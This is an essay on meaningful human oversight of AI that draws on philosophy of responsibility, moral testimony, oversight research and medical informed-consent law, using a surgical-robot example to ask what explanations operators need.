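Someone could accept this conditional conclusion and still deny that the operator needs to be responsible. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives two motives for wanting a responsible person. In its example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses an AI system to assess job applicants, and April is a Black woman whom the system rejects because of her race and gender. The first motive is that Herbert has an incentive to check for discrimination if he can expect to be blamed for it. The second is justice for April. If nobody is responsible, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people built and ran the system that harmed her.

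They allow exceptions. If self-driving vehicles proved clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time for an "explained handover", it might be right to accept that nobody is directly responsible for some accidents. A robot with two seconds to clamp an artery could be a similar case. The repair decision is different as long as the patient is stable enough to give the surgeon time to think.

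### Knowing what one is doing

The first premise is a version of what philosophers call the epistemic condition on responsibility. As Baum and colleagues state it, people are not directly responsible for an action unless they are aware, or in a position to be aware, of what they are doing, its probable consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives. In their example, someone flips a light switch and, because of an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, "flipping the switch" and "electrocuting the neighbour" describe the same action, but the person is responsible only for flipping the switch. Similarly, if an accredited system recommends rejecting April and Herbert has no sign of its bias, he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. A surgeon who could not have known about the patient's earlier decision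 is responsible for repairing the damage but not for overriding the patient.

An uninformed operator may still have been "in a position to be aware". A surgeon who could have read the patient's wishes in the notes before the operation, but did not bother, has a poor excuse. Philosophers call this indirect responsibility, because the surgeon is to blame for the ignorance and, through it, for what the ignorance led to. The premise therefore doesn't excuse every uninformed operator, but it does cover those who had no earlier chance to find out, such as someone on standby whom an agent calls into an unfamiliar situation.

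The epistemic condition is also weaker than the argument needs. If Herbert learned that the system gave weight to race, he would be in a position to know that he was discriminating. Even a list of stand-ins for race, such as April's college and postcode, might make him suspicious enough to look further. But he could also learn that something is wrong from a trustworthy adviser who gave no reasons.

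### Whether a verdict could be enough

Suppose the robot is a reliable judge of moral questions and tells the surgeon only that the repair would be wrong. If the robot is right and the surgeon believes it, the surgeon knows that the repair would be wrong but has no idea why.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". Moral testimony is someone's word on a moral question, and it is "pure" when it comes without reasons. On Hills's account, it can give people moral knowledge but not usually moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists six. Take the moral claim that the surgeon should leave the damage alone, and the reason that a repair would probably breach the limit the patient set. A surgeon who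 understands why the claim is true can

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion from the reason
- supply the reason when given the conclusion
- draw the right conclusion from the reason in a similar but not identical case
- supply the right reason when given the conclusion in such a case.

The last two abilities separate Dr A from Dr B most clearly. Dr A could say what would follow if the patient had set a limit on pain rather than on dependence, or if the forecast had been fifty-fifty, while Dr B would have to ask the robot again. This suggests that changing one fact and asking operators what they would do now is a practical test of whether they judged for themselves or merely agreed.

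Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and partly because of its role in what Hills calls morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone else said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but does not choose the action for the reasons that make it right.

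Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on one another's moral judgement all the time, and are often right to. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They know that their own interests may bias their answer, so they ask a friend and accept what the friend says. Some people are also better than others at certain moral distinctions, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa adds that further reflection can make matters worse, because people who distrust their own judgement may talk themselves out of good advice. This concern applies to a surgeon whose instinct is to repair. If the robot's verdict were reliable, a surgeon who followed it blindly might make better decisions than one who insisted on weighing the reasons.

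Some reliance on moral testimony does look strange. Sliwa describes Sam, who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sliwa thinks Sam's fault is that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Her mistake is to rely on one person about a question that divides thoughtful people, and trusting one expert about a disputed Monet would be the same mistake. Susan always asks her mother what to do, so that she can blame her mother when things go wrong. Sliwa thinks Susan is getting someone else to decide for her, which is different from relying on testimony.

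An operator could easily make Eleanor's and Susan's mistakes. Doctors who have thought hard about the matter could disagree over whether a wish stated in advance should bind them in a situation the patient may not have foreseen. So by Sliwa's own standard, the surgeon should not settle the question on the robot's word alone. Operators who approve an output so that they can point to the machine afterwards are doing what Susan does. Sliwa defends people who have good reason to think their adviser is more reliable than they are on the question at hand. A surgeon might have such a reason for trusting a robot's forecast, but it is harder to see what would justify the same trust in its moral verdicts.

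Hills and Sliwa are closer on what an agent should convey than this dispute suggests. Hills objects to accepting a verdict without reasons, but not to taking advice that one assesses for oneself. Sliwa thinks the line between testimony and advice is blurred, because sensible people think about what they hear. For example, nobody should take cyanide for a headache, even on the advice of a trusted doctor. Sliwa also points out that testimony can include reasons, as when a friend says that an act is wrong because it is cruel. Nothing in Sliwa's argument suggests that an agent should withhold its reasons.

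The philosophical blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at best knowledge, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. Hills (2013) similarly says that a virtuous person would rarely trust moral testimony, but that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

A bigger difficulty for the second premise is that it is about responsibility, while Hills's argument is about virtue and moral worth. People who do something terrible because a trusted adviser called it right do not usually escape blame by saying that they never understood why. The premise therefore seems too strong if responsibility means blameworthiness, but it is more convincing for a different kind of responsibility. Baum and colleagues distinguish accountability, or being a fitting target of blame or praise,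 from answerability, or being able to cite one's reasons for a decision. Dr B might be accountable for leaving the damage alone but could not answer for it, at least not with a reason that concerns the patient.

An operator may not understand a decision even when an agent conveys every reason for it. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to do something, which people usually learn through practice rather than listening. Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A surgeon who has seen former patients live for years with the results of such repairs may grasp the stakes better than a colleague who can explain them fluently. The robot cannot give the colleague that experience by reporting what the patient decided.

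### Where the operator's reasons come from

The third premise is only that operators often depend on the agent for reasons, and some clearly do not. A surgeon who talked to the patient the day before may know more about the patient's wishes than the robot does. Baum and colleagues describe a case in which a machine and a person each have part of the information. The machine's recommendation is the best one given its own data, but combining those data with what the person knows would show that it is terrible. Nobody can combine them unless the machine discloses what it relied on. In the operating theatre, the robot might have the recorded limit and the forecast, while the surgeon remembers the patient having second thoughts about the limit. So operators may need the agent's reasons even when they have plenty of their own.

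Baum and colleagues' main argument concerns disagreement between Herbert and the system. Herbert has reviewed the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against her. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice to keep or drop her is arbitrary. The recommendation is pointless, they argue, when Herbert and the system agree or when his own reasons are conclusive. When they disagree and he is unsure, an unexplained recommendation leaves him not knowing whether he is wronging April or harming his company.

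The dilemma is a little oversimplified, because agreement from an independent source can give Herbert justified confidence. He could also break a tie by asking who has been right more often. Baum and colleagues concede that past performance sometimes helps, but they point out that the two records may be equally good and that nobody can establish a record for some tasks. This reply is especially strong for moral decisions, because a hospital has no set of known correct answers for scoring the surgeon or the robot.

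They recommend that systems give "reason explanations", which state the considerations that led to the recommendation, how strong each one was and what part it played. This lets Herbert work out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. They may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or agree on the facts but disagree about how those facts bear on the decision. Suppose that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has low moral character in the example, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree's value but thinks that a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. A statement that the system would have recommended April without the bribe would not show him where he and the system disagree.

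The distinction is useful for the surgeon too. A note that the patient later withdrew the limit would cancel a reason against the repair rather than add one in its favour, leaving the ordinary medical case for it unopposed. But the surgeon, unlike Herbert, has no recommendation to question, and lacks what philosophers call normative reasons, the facts that really count for or against an option. Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons, the considerations it relied on, whether or not they are true. The argument from disagreement is directly about motivating reasons. It applies to the surgeon only insofar as the robot has information about the patient that the surgeon needs and does not have.

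In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) reach a similar conclusion from Kant's ethics. They argue that moral duties hold between beings who could change places and share the reasons that bind them both. A loan applicant who demands fair treatment from a bank employee must accept that the employee could demand the same if their roles were reversed. An AI system cannot change places with either of them, so the duty stays with the employee. To act as a free agent, the employee must know the reasons for a decision and adopt them as their own. An employee who approves an opaque output can say only that "the AI said so", and acts as an instrument of the system.

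As an argument about freedom, this applies too broadly. The fact that the system is usually right may give the employee a good reason to approve its output. Hills reports a related point from the philosopher Julia Markovits: if a doctor with good evidence tells me to take a medicine, I have good reason to take it, and nobody would call me the doctor's instrument. The argument is more persuasive about what the employee owes the applicant. An applicant who hears only that the system is usually right doesn't learn what was wrong with the application and has nothing to dispute. The same is true of a patient who wakes up and asks why the surgeon left the damage alone.

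The need for reasons therefore depends on why a person is in control, as Davidovic (2023) argues in general terms in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*. If the purpose is safety, some operators need to know only when not to trust the system. If the purpose is responsibility, operators probably need enough explanation to form a justified belief. That is a lower standard than Brand and Nannini's, since a belief can be justified by the reliability of its source. If the purpose is to let the people affected consent to a decision or challenge it, those people need to understand the process themselves, so an explanation given only to the operator is not enough.

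The "must" in the conclusion also needs some care, because designers can sometimes give the operator the reasons in another way. For example, the surgeon could read the patient's wishes before the operation. Baum and colleagues note that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect to satisfy tracking and tracing without explainable systems. But if a conflict first appears during the operation, the robot may be the only source that has both the wish and the new forecast.

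### Four conditions for effective oversight

Reasons are no use to an operator who cannot act on them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can make a difference to the system or its effects.
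- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do what the role requires.

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly is fully responsible but lacks fitting intentions, and so is not an effective overseer.

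An option must have causal power, which rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. An unattractive option still counts as real. Leaving a patient's internal damage unrepaired may be dreadful, but the surgeon can do it and it changes what happens, so the choice between repairing the damage and leaving it alone is real.

An explanation mainly improves the operator's epistemic access and cannot make up for a lack of power, self-control or fitting intentions. If the robot reports the patient's wish after an irreversible cut, the surgeon knows the wish but can no longer act on it. Time pressure can undermine both epistemic access and power, because the operator may be unable to absorb the message or press the button in time. Boredom can undermine self-control. A conflict of roles can undermine fitting intentions, as when one manager has to find the best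 candidates and also guard against unfairness. A surgeon whose hospital judges surgeons by survival rates might have a similar conflict over a patient who would rather not survive in a certain condition.

Oversight can be effective without genuine judgement, as an example from Sterz and colleagues shows. Someone overseeing a factory robot sees that it is milliseconds from injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they acknowledge that others might not. It is certainly good oversight, but the person has weighed nothing, and doesn't need to in an emergency with one obviously right response. The four conditions describe what operators are able and willing to do, and someone who meets all of them can still approve the next output without thinking about it.

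According to Sterz and colleagues, having to justify their decisions may make people more attentive. But if operators must file a report only when they override the system, some will accept outputs they doubt because they are not confident they could explain an override. Requiring a reason whether they accept or override would remove that incentive, though it might also produce many identical reasons.

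### An experiment on restricted choices

*Don't blame me*, the study of drone oversight, tested how narrowing people's choices affects their sense of responsibility when a system does the narrowing. The final sample was 274 people recruited online, who did not need experience with drones. Each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

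A simulated AI system left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, at least one available action would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were, on a seven-point scale.

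In *Don't blame me*, people with one selectable action felt less responsible, and felt they had contributed less to what happened, than people with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, but the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed small differences. The group with one action also decided faster and saved the drone more often. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not detectably improve performance. This is a problem for designers who hope to make decisions safer by removing bad options while leaving people a choice.

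Participants who were offered a single action could still refuse it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The researchers suggest that refusing was a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not rescue the drone. If that is right, the number of buttons matters less than whether the alternatives could produce an acceptable outcome. A surgeon who can only accept or decline a proposed repair has the same choice on the screen as those participants, but declining is a real option because it may be what the patient wanted.

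Some of the difference in felt responsibility between the groups may come from what participants had done rather than how much choice they had. People with several options made more mistakes in the first nine situations, so they were more likely to have crashed a drone through their own wrong choice. People with one option could hardly cause a crash that way unless they refused the option or ran out of time. The stakes were also imaginary, and the decisions were about flying a drone safely, with no conflict of values.

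### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The ratings measure a feeling, and people can feel responsible for something they could not have prevented. In the experiment's tenth situation, for example, no action could save the drone, whether participants saw one available button or six. Yet those who saw several may well have felt that they had chosen badly. Conversely, an operator who stops reading the agent's messages because "the computer handles that" may feel no responsibility for a harm they could easily have prevented.

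This matters for design because it is easier to make operators feel responsible than to give them real control. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which keep operators feeling responsible without giving them any control. They add that it would be unreasonable to hold an operator responsible if the system left only a choice between one suitable and one unsuitable action. A moral explanation could mislead in the same way. If the robot showed the surgeon a moving account of the patient's wishes and then allowed only one course of action, the surgeon might feel fully responsible for a decision that the robot's designers had already made.

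Participants in all groups held the AI system and its developer about equally responsible. The researchers take this as a sign that people treated the system as a moral agent, a status most philosophers would deny it. They worry that overseers who see a system this way may wrongly assume that its recommendations already account for moral considerations. An operator who believes this has a reason to agree even before receiving an explanation. It would help if the agent stated plainly which moral questions it had not considered.

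### The operator as scapegoat

Baum and colleagues see an advantage in keeping a person in control, because after an accident there is then "at least one easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a human operator on board. They call the operator the most salient candidate, though not the only one.

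Critics of human oversight object that it can leave a person blamed for the actions of a machine they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found that this can happen after studying accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, identifies the people Elish had in mind as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in the Uber car. The person nearest to an accident is easy to identify but is not necessarily responsible for it.

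Ben Green, who studies the regulation of algorithms, objects to the policies that put people in this position. Sterz and colleagues report that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that there is little evidence people can provide the oversight these documents expect. People miss a system's errors and override correct outputs, so requiring oversight may mainly make a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposes that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do it. Davidovic, by contrast, allows that a backup driver who makes no statistical difference to safety might still help the public to trust a vehicle. But if that driver can do nothing useful in an emergency, blaming them for a crash would be hard to defend.

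Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but think it is too early to give up on oversight before deciding what effective oversight is. Their conditions also partly answer Elish. If an operator lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control, they were not responsible, whatever their job title. But investigators apply such conditions after something has gone wrong, when the right action looks obvious and the few seconds the operator had seem longer than they were.

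Explaining the moral context could make this problem worse. After a disputed repair, the hospital could produce a log recording that the robot displayed the patient's wish eleven seconds before the surgeon went ahead. The surgeon could no longer claim not to have known about the wish, and the manufacturer could say that its product had worked as required. But the log would prove only that the message was on the screen, not that a surgeon with both hands occupied could have read it, understood that it conflicted with the repair, and weighed the two in eleven seconds.

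## How much explanation is enough

A surgeon who has had time to read the robot's whole message may still not know enough to judge. Van der Waa and colleagues required explanations to be sufficient but left it to later research to define what counts as sufficient. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers do not need perfect knowledge of their situation, only enough to achieve their objectives. That standard is more useful in a factory, where the objective is to stop the robot before it hurts someone, than in an operating theatre, where the surgeon still has to decide what the objective should be.

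Courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, when a patient sues over an operation that went wrong and a judge must decide whether the doctor said enough beforehand. The doctor knows more about the operation than the patient who must consent to it, and cannot pass on everything. These cases suggest four tests: what a competent professional would disclose, what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would find significant, what this particular recipient would find significant, and whether any withheld fact would have changed the choice.

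To compare them, suppose that the robot could tell the surgeon five things:

- The patient has said that they would not want to live if they permanently needed help to eat and wash.
- A repair has a 70% chance of leaving the patient in that state.
- The patient set this limit three years ago.
- The forecast rests on 40 earlier patients.
- The patient is losing blood, as the surgeon can already see.

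### What a competent professional would disclose

The professional test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, and his doctors had not warned him of the risk. Under the Bolam rule, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts their conduct as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The rule is sensible for treatment because a judge is not qualified to choose between two respectable surgical techniques.

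In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords largely applied the same rule to warnings about risk. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the judges Kerr and Reed explained the assumption behind this: if restoring health is the overriding aim, telling patients about a risk is part of treating them, and doctors should decide how much to tell.

For the robot, the test becomes what a competent surgeon would mention when handing the operation to a colleague. Some surgeons would mention the patient's limit, but others might consider the repair routine and leave the limit out. If those others form a responsible body of opinion, a robot that leaves it out passes the test. The 40 earlier patients would probably not come up, because few surgeons could say how many cases their own estimates are based on.

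The test would still appeal to an engineer, because a hospital can write down its handover practice and a robot can follow the written protocol. But a protocol reflects the attitudes of the people whose practice it records. Kerr and Reed objected that the professional test, when applied to warnings, permits differences that come only from how much respect each doctor thinks patients deserve, not from medical science.

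The case before them concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in 1999. Her baby had a 9–10% risk of getting stuck at the shoulders, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because the baby would probably be unharmed even if this happened. The shoulders did get stuck, the baby was short of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he now has cerebral palsy. A caesarean section would have prevented the injury. At the trial, some expert witnesses defended the obstetrician's silence and others criticised it. The Scottish courts applied the professional test and ruled for the hospital.

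### What a reasonable person would find significant

American judges had already developed an alternative in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). A 19-year-old had a back operation with a 1% risk of paralysis. He testified that the surgeon had not mentioned any hazard, and his mother said the surgeon had told her the operation was no more serious than any other. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and can exercise it only if they have enough information to choose intelligently. How much a doctor must disclose therefore depends on what the patient needs to know to make that choice. If medical custom set the limit, doctors would decide how far the patient's right extended.

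The court required doctors to disclose material risks, those to which a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance". It declined to require "full" disclosure, because doctors cannot discuss every remote risk and patients generally do not need them to. A doctor should cover the hazards, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but need not mention what the patient already knows or what everyone knows, such as the danger of infection.

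The UK Supreme Court took much the same view in *Montgomery*. Kerr and Reed accepted that identifying the risks of an operation takes medical expertise, but denied that doctors should therefore decide whether the patient hears about them, since the patient's choice may depend on things outside medicine. They also wrote that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it depends on the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and what the alternatives are. The lower courts had concentrated on the small risk that an emergency during delivery would gravely injure the baby. Kerr and Reed considered the much larger risk of the emergency itself, which can require traumatic procedures on the mother.

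If a reasonable surgeon were in the operator's place, the robot would have to state the patient's limit and the 70% forecast. It should probably also say that the limit is three years old, because a sensible person would wonder whether the patient still held that view. It does not need to mention the blood loss, because the surgeon can see it.

The number of earlier patients is a harder case. If 28 of 40 ended up permanently dependent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The sample size hardly matters if the surgeon would make the same choice at either end of that range, but it matters a great deal if the surgeon thinks a repair is justified when the risk is below 60%. So the robot cannot always judge whether a fact is material without some idea of how the surgeon will weigh other facts.

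A longer message is not always safer under this test. Kerr and Reed wrote that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient cannot be expected to grasp. A longer message also takes up more of a surgeon's time in the middle of an operation.

### What this operator would find significant

The hypothetical reasonable person may not share the concerns of the person who has to choose. The patient in the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992) was already blind in one eye, risked losing the sight of the other, and had asked anxiously about risks. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that she herself would. Kerr and Reed adopted both parts of this test.

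The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* had rejected a wholly personal standard. They agreed that it would be best for patients to hear whatever they would consider significant, but it would be unfair to hold doctors liable for not knowing what that was. The Australian rule is a reasonable compromise, because a doctor does not have to guess at unspoken concerns but cannot ignore one that the patient has voiced.

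Doctors also can't wait for a patient to ask the right question before explaining a risk. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the size of her baby. Her obstetrician testified that she would have explained the danger if Montgomery had asked about specific risks, and the trial judge held that a general worry was not enough to create a duty to explain. Kerr and Reed called this a "reversal of logic", because the people who know least about the risks are the least able to ask precise questions about them and most need the information.

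Explanations that an agent gives only on request call for caution. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a user ask why a robot plans to do one thing rather than another. The system builds a second plan around the user's suggestion and explains the moral differences between the two. One example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which Frank, a retired jewel thief, plans a heist with his robot carer to impress a woman. Frank could ask why they are staging a heist rather than buying her flowers.

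A user study indicated that these comparisons help people understand the principles behind a plan, sometimes more than an explanation of the plan alone. But Frank has to think of the flowers himself. Similarly, a surgeon can ask why the robot suggests one technique rather than another, but has no reason to ask about the patient's limit without having heard of it.

To tailor the explanation to this surgeon, the robot would mostly need to account for what the surgeon already knows. If the surgeon discussed the limit with the patient yesterday, the robot may only need to add the forecast. A surgeon who joined by remote control a minute ago needs much more. A robot could do this well if it kept a record of what each surgeon had read and asked. However, the same record might show which facts make a surgeon give in, and a manufacturer could use it to influence decisions.

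### Who decides which options are reasonable

Someone also has to decide which options an explanation should mention. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a 39-year-old man admitted to hospital with chest pains in 2012. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He was not in pain when she saw him, and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and that he would have taken them.

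The court ruled against the family and applied the professional test to the doctor's judgment of which treatments are reasonable. It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor need not mention them. The doctor must explain all four reasonable treatments, including those the doctor does not recommend, and the option of having no treatment if that is reasonable. The court argued that under a broader duty, doctors would have to tell patients about treatments they thought unsuitable, patients would receive too much information, and doctors would not know what the law expected of them.

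In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2024), the family's counsel made the good objection that calling a treatment clinically suitable involves a value judgement, which patients cannot disagree with if they never learn that the treatment exists. The court replied that doctors must disclose every reasonable treatment, not only those they prefer. This limits a doctor's personal bias but does not remove the value judgement, because doctors can call a treatment "unreasonable" either because it will not work or because they do not think its result is worth having.

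The distinction is especially important for an agent that rules out options before it calls the operator. The robot has no reason to offer a patch that could not close the damaged tissue, and surgeons should set that rule. But leaving the damage alone is rarely a good treatment by the usual aims of surgery, so a robot that learned from ordinary practice might rule it out even though it best fits the patient's wish. The robot's designers should therefore rely on doctors to judge what can work, but keep any feasible option that doctors reject only because they would not value the result.

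### Choosing for someone else

Informed consent protects people choosing for themselves, whereas an operator chooses for others. This difference affects all the tests, most of all the one about the particular recipient.

Patients may decide for whatever reasons they like. Kerr and Reed recount that one judge in *Sidaway* accepted a patient's right to make even an irrational judgement. That is why a patient's personal concerns can determine what a doctor must disclose. A surgeon's personal concerns do not have the same authority over someone else's body. A surgeon who thinks wishes stated in advance are worthless would attach no significance to the limit, so a robot that applied the test literally could leave it out. An explanation should therefore adapt to what the operator knows but not to what the operator values, because the values that matter here are the patient's.

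A patient may also choose not to hear about the risks, just as people may ignore the leaflet that comes with their medicine. But a surgeon who told the robot to skip the patient's wishes would be giving up a protection that belongs to the patient.

In other cases, an operator should receive less information than a patient could demand. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation because they dislike the hospital's owner. But a surgeon should not consider the patient's criminal record or who is paying the bill, so the robot can withhold both, even if this surgeon would find them highly significant.

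Designers could easily abuse that permission. Montgomery's obstetrician kept quiet about a risk partly because she expected women who knew about it to ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. Kerr and Reed allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to do so in order to prevent a choice they disagree with. A manufacturer might be tempted to hide limits that patients had set because surgeons who saw them abandoned too many repairs. This would wrong the patient, whose decision could have no effect if nobody in the operating theatre knew about it. It would not violate the surgeon's right to self-determination, because the surgeon is not choosing for themselves.

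Another difference is that the expert in a consultation usually knows more about medicine than the person they inform, whereas the surgeon is an expert too and may know more than the robot about everything except the forecast and the patient's record. An explanation written for a lay reader would cover what surgeons already learned in training and leave out technical detail they could use.

With these changes, the reasonable-person test is the best of the four standards for what the explanation must contain. The robot should tell the surgeon whatever a reasonable person with the same training, deciding for this patient and answerable to the patient, would find significant and not already know. In the example, that means the limit, its date and the forecast, plus the sample size if the decision is close. Designers will still have to use judgement to apply the standard, mostly before they know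 the case.

### Whether a withheld fact would have changed the choice

Courts use the remaining test for another purpose. Patients who sue over a missing warning must show that the warning would have made a difference, because the doctor's silence did not harm someone who would have had the operation anyway. The Council's report of *McCulloch* recounts the case of Mrs Duce, who insisted on a hysterectomy after years of painful periods and was left with chronic pain. Her claim failed partly because the trial judge found that she would have had the operation even if warned.

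Testing whether a fact changes an operator's choice has the advantage that researchers could measure the result. They could put surgeons in a simulator, show half of them the patient's limit, and compare the two groups' choices. If a fact made no difference, designers might feel safe leaving it out.

Asking people afterwards what they would have done would be much less reliable. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* thought that patients who say they would have refused an operation are doing little more than guessing, perhaps influenced by the injury. It therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. A simulator avoids hindsight, but it shows only how groups of surgeons respond, not how the fact would have affected the particular surgeon in the operating theatre.

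The result also depends on how one describes the missing fact. The trial judge found that Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the very small risk of grave injury. But her own obstetrician testified that she would "no doubt" have requested one if she had heard about shoulder dystocia, and the Supreme Court overturned the judge's finding. An experiment on the robot could go wrong in the same way if it tested only the patient's risk of dying during the repair and not the risk of permanent dependence afterwards.

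Testing whether a fact would change the surgeon's choice is useful for detecting serious omissions, but too crude to define a sufficient explanation, even if the effect could be measured perfectly. The patient's criminal record might change a surgeon's choice, so the robot would have to disclose it. If a surgeon always repairs damage, no disclosure would change the choice, so the robot could leave out everything. Another surgeon might leave the damage alone because a repair looked technically difficult. Learning about the limit would not change that choice, but it would give the surgeon a better reason for it and something to tell the patient afterwards.

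### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Logic offers more exact definitions. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, describes a program that represents an ethical principle as a formula, checks whether an action satisfies it, and works out reasons for the verdict. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the verdict and contains nothing superfluous. A necessary reason is a condition, also with nothing superfluous, without which the program would have reached the opposite verdict.

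Suppose that the patient has set two limits, one against permanent dependence on others and one against losing the ability to speak. Let D mean that the repair would make the patient permanently dependent, and S that it would take away the patient's speech. A simple rule forbids any repair that breaches a limit:

the repair is impermissible if and only if D or S

The robot forecasts that both D and S are true. Either one alone would make the repair impermissible, so each is a sufficient reason. Neither is necessary, because the repair would still be impermissible if only one of them turned out to be false. The necessary reason is "D or S". To make the repair permissible, the surgeon would have to avoid both outcomes.

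Now suppose the robot gives only one sufficient reason, that the repair is impermissible because it would leave the patient permanently dependent. This is logically correct, but the surgeon then uses another technique that avoids the dependence, and the patient wakes up unable to speak, a harm the robot didn't mention. Krarup and colleagues describe the same problem in a plan that contains two bad actions. Naming one is enough to explain why the plan is impermissible, but the user must know about both to correct it.

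The example also shows why testing withheld facts one at a time can mislead. If researchers hid only the limit on dependence, surgeons who respected the limit on speech would still leave the damage alone. The same would happen if researchers hid only the limit on speech. Each fact would appear to make no difference, yet surgeons who saw neither might well go ahead. Researchers would have to withhold facts together as well as one at a time.

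A sufficient reason can also include something so obvious that it distracts from the point. In one of Lindner and Möllney's examples, a trolley is about to kill one person, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills someone else instead. Under a principle that forbids causing harm, the bystander may refrain. One sufficient reason their program finds is that refraining does not cause the first person's death and that the second person's survival is not bad, although nobody would ask about the latter.

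They therefore look for a necessary reason that forms part of a sufficient one. Here, that reason is that refraining does not cause the first person's death, which is a much better explanation. But the method yields no reason when either of two facts would guarantee the verdict on its own, as with the patient's two limits. They acknowledge this and suggest that a system should then use one of the other types of reason.

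They also acknowledge that their program ignores what the listener knows. Someone who has never heard of the principle against causing harm may not see why causing a death is enough to decide the matter. Some correct reasons are also irrelevant. In an example they take from the philosopher Michael Stocker, a person visiting a friend in hospital explains that visiting is not bad, when the friend would expect to hear something about care.

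For an operator, a more basic problem is that reasons sufficient for a verdict may not be enough to make the decision. Under the simple rule, D and S determine the verdict, so the explanation does not have to mention that the patient may die without the repair. A surgeon who has to judge the case needs to know this, because it is the main reason to do the repair. The surgeon may also reject the rule, for example because the patient set the limits while depressed, and a proof that the repair breaks the rule would then be of little use.

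### What the law asks of AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers understand the system, can monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and can intervene. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act does not adopt any of the four tests.

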